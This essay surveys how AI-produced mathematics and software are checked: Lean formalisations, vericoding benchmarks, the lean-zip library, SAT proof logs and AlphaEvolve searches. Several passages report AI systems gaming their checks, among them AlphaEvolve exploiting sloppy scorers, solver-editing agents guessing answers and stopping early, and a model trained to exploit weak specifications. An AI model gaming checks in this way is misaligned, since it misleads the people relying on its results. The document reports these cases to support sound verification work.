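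They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code contains a genuine solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, different from the one in the paper. OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch and said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

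That reply is plausible, and it supports the theorem. It also means that the paper's own proof has not been formally checked and needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI had described its code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the paper. That description is fair if "results" means the main theorem, but not if it includes the lemmas.

### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their argument starts from a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. For one of them, *p*<sub>*e*</sub>, the textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number (counting zero) for which *p*<sub>*e*</sub>(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

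The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *n* exists. For the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, setting *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 solves the equation for every *n*, so no natural number qualifies and *r* is undefined. A careless translation into Lean still compiles, because the library defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, much as it defines 1/0 as 0. The code therefore has *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and proves the identity.

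A faithful translator would have to notice that *n* doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when *k* is at least 9, no algorithm can tell for every *e* whether *n* exists, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem. The proof uses the known result that for every program there is such a polynomial whose equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input *n*. The number *n* in the textbook then exists exactly when some input makes the program run forever. An algorithm could use the oracle to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program halts on all of them, the search would never end.

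More elaborate definitions make the problem even harder. The team measures difficulty by the number of limits a computation needs. The halting problem needs one, because a program can answer "doesn't halt" and switch to "halts" if the other program stops. Its answer is eventually right, though nobody can be sure when. Deciding whether *n* exists needs two nested limits, and similar definitions can require any larger number.

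The theorem rules out a tool that correctly either translates or refuses every possible text, but it has much less force for real papers. Like Rice's theorem, it concerns a procedure that must always answer, whereas a translator could return "unknown". It could also write "such an *n* exists" as a separate claim and mark it as unproved until the author supplies a proof. Mathematicians already expect a paper that defines the smallest number with some property to show that such a number exists. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code also did not arise in this way, since *m* + 4 and *m* + 5 can be told apart without an oracle.

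Meta's attempt at the second task is more worrying. In spring 2026 it announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the code. Meta had reported that 56% of one book's target statements were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only with results that Lean's library already contained. These comments on particular books are not an audit of all 26, but they suggest that faithful translation was failing for ordinary reasons, long before any limit of computability applied.

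### The 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, which Buzzard discusses in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). About 45% of the papers (roughly 325) came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of them formalised, because of a sign error.

Three withdrawals are little evidence that formalisation kept the errors out. It may well have done so, since formalising a theorem forces a system to deal with every sign. But if the withdrawals had fallen on papers at random, all three would have missed the formalised ones about 17% of the time (0.55³). And if the three papers share one mistake, as Buzzard's wording suggests, they are closer to a single case.

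"Some Lean code" could mean anything from one lemma to the whole paper. Buzzard thinks such code is an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs further tests before it can be treated as one. By 12 November nobody had systematically run those tests on OpenAI's release.

### Yang–Mills and the meaning of "existence"

OpenAI announced another result, on Yang–Mills theory, while withholding both the written proof and the Lean proof. The theory underlies the standard account of three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem on this theory asks for a proof that it exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog at Columbia University, quotes a press release in which OpenAI dated its written proof of existence to 9 September and the completed Lean proof to 16 October. OpenAI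 announced the result on 26 October and gave the material to a committee of five physicists. A group of mathematicians formed to advise the company called for it to release the material immediately.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported on 3 November that the committee was checking whether the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones and the written treatment. A week later the committee said it was satisfied and released the Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* puts the code at about a million lines and quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

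On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released everything else they held, including the written proof, with each item marked as unassessed. They also explained that their review had found the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim slightly too weak to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

Even the stronger version may fall short of the prize problem. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless other arguments establish the properties of what exists. Roughly, a weak existence proof builds a series of approximations and shows that some of them must converge, without determining what they converge to. Similarly, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an infinite selection that converges, but knowing this doesn't reveal the limit.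 *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the Columbia blog, argues that OpenAI's proof is exactly this kind and that the company was misleading when it called the result part of the Millennium problem. The committee, of which Jaffe is a member, judged that OpenAI had proved existence. Witten calls the proof a very important milestone. Nobody claims that it establishes the mass gap.

The wider claims have less support. OpenAI also announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the same blog, objects that the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires, and describes the committee's assessments of this part as highly incomplete. If the theory does lack a Higgs field, it does not complete the Standard Model, whatever a check of the Lean code shows.

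Another recent result avoided the problem of mismatched proofs because it had no accompanying paper. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians reported the next day that several checkers had accepted it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all those checkers have unnoticed bugs. This assumes that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The release also lacks an argument that mathematicians can read, and they expect to spend months extracting one.

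### What to ask for

A reader who sees "verified in Lean" should first ask for the exact formal statement, every definition it uses, and the version of the code. The version matters because authors keep editing their files. Bastounis and colleagues, for example, based their comparison on OpenAI's code as it stood on a specific date.

The reader also needs a map from each numbered claim in the paper to its counterpart in the code. For the Navier–Stokes paper, such a map would include these rows:

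| Claim in the paper | Counterpart in the code | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of a smooth flow (alternative C) | Statement from DeepMind's collection | Code solves the prize problem, according to Hansen |
| Bound on *N*<sup>−1</sup>*F* (equation 8.19) | `norm_derivativeWord_inverse_le` | Code is weaker: *m* + 5 derivatives, not *m* + 4 |
| Bound on the effect of pressure (equation 10.19) | `exists_uniform_actual_pressure_flux_bound` | Different bound, different proof |

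If a lemma's statement in the paper matches the one Lean checked, the lemma is true however Lean proved it, and others can reuse it. A reader who wants to rely on the paper's reasoning also needs the paper's argument to match the Lean proof, and the map should mark where they differ. An AI system can draft the map, but a person has to check at least the entries for claims that others will use.

Finally, the reader should ask for a list of what the authors did not formalise. For OpenAI's October release, that list would include more than half of the papers and any unformalised parts of the rest. For Navier–Stokes, it would include the paper's own proofs of the two bounds in the table, which a human referee still needs to check.

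## Proving that AI-written programs are correct

A formal result in mathematics consists of a statement and a proof. A verified program also includes code that someone will run. A person still has to confirm that the specification is right, and a checker still has to accept the proof. But the proof describes an idealised program, while the actual program runs on a real computer alongside unverified code.

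### One small loop

A function's specification usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input, and the postcondition states what must then be true of the output. The example below divides one whole number by another. It uses the notation of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

```
method Divide(a: nat, b: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires b > 0
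  ensures a == q * b + r && r < b
{
  q := 0;
  r := a;
  while r >= b
    invariant a == q * b + r
  {
    r := r - b;
    q := q + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line gives the precondition and the `ensures` line gives the postcondition. The program starts with *r* = *a*, subtracts *b* from *r* until *r* is smaller than *b*, and counts the subtractions in *q*. When it divides 17 by 5, the pair (*q*, *r*) changes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), then (2, 7), then (3, 2), so the answer is 3 with remainder 2.

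The proof must cover every *a* and *b*, even though the number of passes through the loop varies. It uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and after each one. Here the invariant is *a* = *q* × *b* + *r*, and the proof has four steps.

1. At the start, *q* is 0 and *r* is *a*, and 0 × *b* + *a* does equal *a*.
2. Suppose the invariant holds before a pass. The pass adds 1 to *q* and subtracts *b* from *r*. Since (*q* + 1) × *b* + (*r* − *b*) equals *q* × *b* + *r*, the invariant still holds. A pass begins only if *r* is at least *b*, so *r* can't become negative.
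3. The loop ends when *r* is smaller than *b*. That fact and the invariant together are the postcondition.
4. The loop must end, because each pass lowers *r* by at least 1 and *r* can't fall below 0.

Only step 4 uses the precondition. If *b* were 0, *r* would never change and the program would run forever.

Choosing the invariant is the hard part. "*r* is at most *a*" also stays true throughout, but it is too weak to prove the postcondition. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on writing verified programs. The models produced code easily but had more trouble with invariants and the other parts of a proof.

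### Automated provers and proof assistants

Dafny turns the program and its invariants into formulas much like Necula's verification conditions, and passes them to an automatic solver. For the division program, these formulas correspond roughly to the four steps above. If the solver can't prove a formula, the author adds a better invariant or an intermediate claim. *AlgoVeri* (2026) calls these additions "ghost" instructions, because they guide the prover without affecting the running program. Verus works similarly for programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software.

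In Lean, the author writes the function, states a separate theorem about it and proves the theorem with tactics. This usually takes more work than using Dafny, but it leaves a proof that the kernel and external checkers can examine, whereas Dafny's users normally have to trust the solver.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes the choice as a trade-off in which more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura adds that proofs relying on a solver often break when the solver changes, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. De Moura created Lean, so he has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the problem is a serious one for anyone who has to maintain such proofs for years.

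The languages also differ in that Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, whereas Rust's have a fixed size. In a 64-bit version of the division program, Verus would also require a proof that *q* + 1 never exceeds the largest 64-bit number, which is true because (*q* + 1) × *b* is at most *a* whenever a pass begins. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, recounts how Java's standard binary search had an overflow bug for nearly a decade. To find the midpoint between two positions, it added them and halved the sum, but on very large arrays the sum overflowed, which a proof about unlimited whole numbers would have missed.

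### What the 2025 benchmarks measured

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean generating code and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification. Their benchmark, released in September 2025, has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The team collected them from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software, and used language models to translate many of them between the three languages. One task is to add two binary numbers, given as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the output to be a valid list whose value equals the sum of the inputs.

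Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten on the hardest set, and received the verifier's error messages after each failed attempt. The best-known results count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it.

| Language | Solved by any of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

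These figures don't rank the languages fairly, because the sets of tasks differ and the models had seen little Lean code of this kind. The Lean set included 603 tasks in a new format, of which the nine models together solved 7.6%. The team also inspected a small sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had a specification that was too weak and another 15% had one that was badly translated. So roughly a quarter of these were valid proofs about a different task from the one intended.

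VERINA, also from 2025, has 189 Lean tasks and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. OpenAI's o3 model wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and adequate specifications for 52.3%, but proofs for only 4.9%.

### How far the scores have moved

The low proof scores have since risen. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EasyProver system settled all 189 VERINA tasks in October 2026. EasyProver uses Claude Fable 5 without extra training, and its agents can hand parts of a proof to other agents.

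"Settled" includes refutations, which are proofs that the supplied program does not meet the supplied specification. This matters when comparing scores. Ganguly and colleagues list two scores for Harmonic's Aristotle from 2025, 160 tasks proved and 183 settled. If both come from the same run, Aristotle refuted 23 tasks, which no sound prover could have proved.

Much of the progress came from changes in how people ran the models. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) repeated 423 of the Lean tasks from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, including all of VERINA. Under nearly the original procedure and with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason, keep a record of its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0%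 within 50.

Amrollahi and colleagues, by contrast, found low scores even with 2026 models. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 up to 50 attempts at each proof but limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. *P<sup>3</sup>* (2026) instead had an agent plan the program and its proof together before writing either. These different conditions explain why their results on VERINA appear contradictory.

| System | Conditions | What it wrote | Result | Reported by |
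|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 attempts, short replies | Code and proof | 15.3% | Amrollahi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 attempts, no reasoning | Code and proof | 21.7% | Yao |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent with joint planning | Code and proof | 74.6% | *P<sup>3</sup>* |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 calls, reasoning and search | Code and proof | 96.3% | Yao |
| EasyProver | Many agents | Proof only | 100%, with refutations | Ganguly and colleagues |

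A low proof score also doesn't mean the programs are wrong. In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of Opus 4.6's programs passed every test, but the model could neither prove them correct nor find a counterexample.

Newer benchmarks are closer to ordinary software. For one of them, Ganguly and colleagues had AI agents solve programming puzzles in Rust, then used a tool to translate the solutions into Lean. The proofs have to deal with overflow, out-of-range indexes and every other way the Rust program could fail. Given up to 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It disproved none, but some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI agent wrote them.

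*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole projects. Its 43 projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications spread over many files, and agents have to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects. Agents often tackled each specification separately when they needed a shared set of lemmas, and in the harder projects they sometimes rewrote one function and broke proofs elsewhere. People also make these mistakes in large projects, and a benchmark of single functions would not have revealed them.

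### lean-zip: a compression library written and proved by AI

zlib is a widely used library that compresses data. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude write a version in Lean, called lean-zip. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent and about 653 accepted changes between February and April. The model had no special training in theorem proving. De Moura describes the work in four stages:

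1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated and proved theorems about the code.
4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving that it gives the same results. This was still under way when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem is about a round trip. For every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte), and for every compression level *l*,

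decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*

De Moura explains that the size limit isn't part of the compression format. Claude's proof needed a bound on the number of steps, and Claude chose one large enough for the proof to work. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

The theorem would also be true of a pair of functions that return their input unchanged. On its own, it doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, or require lean-zip to read files compressed by other programs. The tests in stage 2 are evidence for compatibility with zlib. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that lean-zip's compressor never produced, which are the files an attacker would send.

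kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with such files. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that another Claude agent wouldn't know that the code was verified, and asked it to find bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for failures. In about 19 hours they ran the code 105,823,818 times. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib.

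The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs. The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved any theorems about. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes could therefore crash the program.

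The second bug was in how Lean's runtime manages memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes, but it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. If a file's stated size is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a proof about Lean code can't reveal it because the runtime is written in C++.

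If the archive reader had checked the false size before passing it to the runtime, lean-zip would have been safe from both bugs. The fuzzing result is good evidence that the library is hard to attack, but weaker evidence for the round-trip theorem. Fuzzers of this kind mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems.

### Where people find faults in verified software

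kirancodes.me compares lean-zip with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. Csmith exposed hundreds of bugs in other compilers, many of them in the optimisation stages. In CompCert, it found bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the source code, but none in the verified optimisation stages.

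In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three verified systems in which several computers work together. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, for example where a system exchanged messages over the network or saved data to disk. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools. They then built a testing toolkit aimed at these places, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

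A compiler, three distributed systems and a compression library are a small sample, but in all five, proofs removed the kinds of error they covered, and the remaining bugs were in the surrounding code or assumptions. When testing time is limited, most of it should therefore go to the boundary between the verified program and its surroundings, which a fuzzer can test without access to the proof.

### What a functional proof leaves out

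A functional proof establishes which outputs a program returns. The proof of the division program at the start of this section does this completely, but the program could still fail its users in several ways.

- It could take too long. Dividing 10<sup>18</sup> by 1 takes 10<sup>18</sup> passes, or about 32 years at a billion passes a second. Step 4 proves only that the program eventually stops.
- It could run out of memory. The division program needs very little, but a decompressor can turn a tiny file into an enormous one. One of lean-zip's decompression functions therefore takes a maximum output size from the user.
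- Its running time could reveal a secret. The loop takes longer when the quotient is larger, so somebody who knows *b* and can time the program learns roughly what *a* is. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that takes a different path depending on the bits of the key.
- The hardware could be faulty. If a memory error changes *r* between two passes, the invariant no longer holds and the answer may be wrong.
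- Other code could break the precondition. If an unverified program calls the function with *b* = 0, the function never returns.

A specification can include most of these. For example, the author could require the division program to finish within *a* passes, and the same invariant would help prove it. Timing leaks are harder to rule out, because the proof has to describe what the processor does, and a compiler may add a leak that the source code didn't have. For hardware, a proof can cover the chip's design but not damage to a particular chip.

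### Whether verification will become routine

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. The seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work for each line of code. For most software, this much work costs more than the bugs do. If a model can write the proofs and a checker rejects the bad ones, verification becomes less expensive, and Kleppmann would then prefer verified AI code to handwritten code.

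Recent costs support this part of his argument. VeriContest is a benchmark of verified programming problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs of all its theorems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Proving these is much easier than verifying an operating-system kernel, so the two costs aren't directly comparable, but a dollar is a small amount to spend on verifying an ordinary function.

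De Moura goes further and expects developers to rebuild cryptography, databases and other basic software with proofs included. He argues that a model can tailor its code to any fixed set of tests, but that "a proof cannot be gamed". However, a model can exploit weak specifications, as Tan found after training one to write verified Dafny programs. Its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because it had learned to do this. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark.

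Both forecasters expect writing specifications to become the main work. Kleppmann thinks writing one is still far easier than writing a proof by hand. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having the AI prove that a fast one always gives the same answer. This should work well for compression, sorting or encryption, where a simple version exists and the requirements rarely change. It helps much less with a payroll system, where the hard part is knowing the rules, which change every year. An AI system can redo the proofs after each change, but somebody who understands payroll has to read the new specification.

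De Moura also expects verified parts to fit together safely, since each has a proof about how it interacts with the others. That requires each part to meet the preconditions of the parts it uses, and somebody still has to specify what the whole system should do. CC gives an example from Ethereum, a network that runs financial programs. A proof that Ethereum's addition instruction is correct doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a badly designed loan contract.

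Verification therefore seems likely to become routine first for widely shared components with short, stable specifications. The evidence for other software is thin, because most benchmarks supply the specification. The team that solved VeriContest also verifies code for customers, where it has to write the specifications from scratch, and it does not yet know how much of its success will carry over to that work.

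## Checking answers from solvers, numerical searches and remote computation

A proof about a program covers every input in advance, but most programs have no such proof. People can still check a program's answers one at a time if each comes with a certificate.

### Satisfiability solvers and proof logs

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of clauses about true-or-false variables and looks for values that make every clause true. Chip designers use such solvers to look for faults by writing clauses that can all be true exactly when some input makes the circuit give a wrong output. If the clauses have no solution, the circuit has no such fault.

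Consider these four clauses:

1. *a* or *b*
2. *a* or not *b*
3. not *a* or *b*
4. not *a* or not *b*

The first three clauses have a solution where *a* and *b* are both true. A checker substitutes those values and confirms that each clause contains something true. This is quick even for millions of clauses.

The four clauses together have no solution. With two variables, a checker could simply try all four combinations, but 1,000 variables have more than 10<sup>300</sup>. The solver therefore writes a proof log, a list of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which nothing can make true. Here the log needs only two:

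5. *a*. If *a* were false, clause 1 would force *b* to be true and clause 2 would force it to be false.
6. The empty clause. Clause 5 makes *a* true, clause 3 then makes *b* true, and clause 4 fails.

Solvers commonly write their logs in a format called DRAT, which lists the new clauses and any old ones the solver has deleted. The checker has to work out for itself which earlier clauses justify each step. The LRAT format includes that information. If *a* is variable 1 and *b* is variable 2, the log above becomes:

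```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each zero ends a list. The first line gives the new clause's number (5), its content (*a*) and the clauses that justify it (1 and 2). The second line's clause is empty, and clauses 5, 3 and 4 justify it. Both formats also allow a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding it can't turn a solvable list of clauses into an unsolvable one.

An LRAT checker does no searching, so it can be simple enough to prove correct in a proof assistant. One such checker, cake_lpr, has a correctness proof that extends down to its machine code. A solver can write a DRAT log, an ordinary program can convert it to LRAT, and a verified checker can then check the result against the original clauses. A mistake by the solver or the converter may make the checker reject the proof, but it won't make the checker accept a false result.

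An accepted log certifies only that these clauses have no solution, not that they describe the circuit correctly.

### Solvers that language models wrote or tuned

*AutoSAT* (2024) reports that language models asked to write a SAT solver from scratch produced only a basic version of a method from the 1960s. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, instead started from five solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition and had Claude agents edit them over 70 rounds. They then ran the edited solvers on the 2025 competition's problems, which the agents had not seen. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems within the time limit, against 334 for that year's winner. The team made these measurements on its own computers, where the winner also solved more problems than its official 327.

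Each new version first had to compile and run on 115 easy formulas. The team then ran it on a larger set of problems with known answers, substituting every claimed solution into the original problem and passing every DRAT log to an external checker. Four versions failed this validation, and 11 crashed on some problems.

These checks were needed because, in early trials without a fixed set of rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that the formula had a solution. The team also withheld the competition's speed score for the first 33 rounds so that the agents would not tailor the solver to it.

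Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. These tests are good evidence, but they don't prove that tens of thousands of lines of code are correct. Anyone who runs such a solver on a new formula should still obtain the solution or the log and check it.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) checked the answer to every problem in its experiments. It substituted each solution into the formula and used a program called drat-trim to check logged proofs that no solution exists. It also compared the answers of different solvers. The comparison mainly tests the checkers, because a formula can't have both a valid solution and a valid proof that none exists. This test is useful because drat-trim is itself unverified.

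*LLM2SMT* (2026) presents a solver for a richer kind of formula that an agent wrote entirely from scratch. It solved nearly as many problems as the established solvers z3 and cvc5, though only in one branch of logic. Producing proofs for Lean was the hardest part. The agent needed a lot of human guidance and had trouble recording everything the solver had computed. Proof production still fails on some problems, which leaves the user without a certificate for answers that may well be right.

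### How AlphaEvolve searches

Many problems in mathematics involve finding an object that is as large, small or dense as possible. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for such objects by writing programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports trying it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve's search loop has three steps.

1. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
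2. An evaluator, a fixed program that the user usually supplies, runs each version and gives it a score.
3. The versions with higher scores become the material for the next round.

The team mostly had AlphaEvolve write search methods rather than the objects themselves. Each method gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

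The final object is the certificate, and for some problems a checker can examine it exactly. A difference basis for *n* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 6:

1 − 0 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3, 4 − 0 = 4, 6 − 1 = 5, 6 − 0 = 6

Mathematicians want to know how small the square of the set's size, divided by *n*, can be. In this example it is 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that covers every whole number up to 6,166, which gives 2.6571. AlphaEvolve found a set that gives 2.6390, but it beat the record only after the researchers had shown it code for a known construction. To check a set of 128 numbers, a program subtracts 8,128 pairs of whole numbers, without rounding, and confirms that every number from 1 to *n* appears among the results.

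This certifies that 2.6390 is achievable, but not that nothing lower is possible. Mathematicians have proved that the value can't fall below about 2.434, and raising that bound takes a mathematical argument, because a better example can only lower the 2.6390 figure.

AlphaEvolve doesn't prove general theorems either. As *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses, a mathematician still has to turn a pattern in finitely many tests into a general statement. For example, Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a grid whose coordinates are remainders on division by a prime *p*. It found a recipe for such sets in three dimensions for primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. For *p* = 5, the recipe uses 53 of the 125 points, and a program can confirm that these include a line in each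 of the 31 directions.

To cover every such prime, Google's Deep Think system derived a proof and a formula for the set's size, *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8. AlphaProof translated a proof of this kind into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

### Searches that exploit a loose scorer

AlphaEvolve searches for high scores, so it will exploit an error in the scorer if that is the easiest way to get one. This happened on the first problem the team tried, which was to find a function that maximises a ratio of integrals. The scorer estimated the integrals numerically, by evaluating the function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited this and got an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the true maximum is at most 0.411, so any higher score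 had to be an error, but on a problem without a known limit it might have been mistaken for a discovery.

Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose values cannot change unnoticed between sample points. They found similar trouble where a scorer tested a condition such as "this function is never negative" at separate points. For example, (*x* − 0.505)² − 0.00001 is positive at every multiple of 0.01 but negative at 0.505.

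*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes another kind of cheat. The researchers were studying a procedure that repairs the sharp points of a geometric shape step by step. They wanted AlphaEvolve to find a measure of how bad the shape still is, which would fall as the repair progressed. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve instead used information that revealed how many steps had passed, such as a count of objects the procedure creates. The negative of the step count falls at every step, whether or not the shape improves, and it can fall forever, so it can't show that the procedure ends. Redesigning the scorer to match the mathematical goal took more time than anything else in the project.

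A stricter scorer can close all of these loopholes, but only if somebody thinks of them first, so it is worth checking the final object with a separate program that the search never used for feedback.

### Rounding, exact arithmetic and intervals

Rounding can make even a well-designed scorer go wrong. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 is zero, but a computer using double precision, the usual number format, gets about 5.6 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. None of the three numbers has a finite binary expansion, so the computer stores each one with a slight error. A scorer that requires the result to be greater than zero would wrongly accept it.

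Ignoring differences below some tolerance, such as 10<sup>−12</sup>, prevents this error but makes the scorer miss any real violation smaller than the tolerance. A search that tries millions of candidates may well find one. Two methods avoid the problem.

Exact arithmetic stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers, so 1/10 + 2/10 − 3/10 is exactly zero and the test for a positive value correctly fails. Exact arithmetic is slower because the whole numbers can become very long.

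Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards, so the true value stays between them. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives an interval from about −1.1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> to 5.6 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. An interval entirely above zero would prove that the value is positive, but this one includes zero, so the checker can't conclude that. Intervals can also cover every point in a range at once. For *x* between 0.50 and 0.51, the function from the sampling example gives an interval from −0.00001 to 0.000015, so the checker can't certify that the function is never negative there.

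A search can sometimes use rounded numbers and leave the exact check until the end. The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound on this number from 592 to 593. Its scorer added up the overlaps between the spheres in floating-point arithmetic, where the total may never reach exactly zero. Once the total was below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, simple mathematical results were enough to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

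Such an arrangement can be checked exactly if each sphere's direction is given as a point with whole-number coordinates. Two of the outer spheres don't overlap if their directions, seen from the centre, are at least 60° apart. This is true whenever the two points are at least as far from each other as each is from the centre. The angle at the centre is then opposite the longest side of the triangle they form with the centre, so it is the largest angle and must be at least 60°. For 593 points, a checker compares squared distances, which are whole numbers, for 175,528 pairs.

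On another problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried two scorers, a fast one in floating-point arithmetic, which they call "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one in exact fractions. Using the fast scorer to guide the search and the exact one for the final check seems sensible.

### Proving that a particular model gave an answer

A customer who sends a question to a company's model usually can't tell which model answered, and the company could save money by substituting a smaller one. The customer may be unable to repeat the computation, because the model may need expensive hardware and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may be secret. A cryptographic proof of execution addresses this problem in three steps.

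1. **Commitment.** The company publishes a short string computed from the weights. It can't later find different weights that fit the same string.
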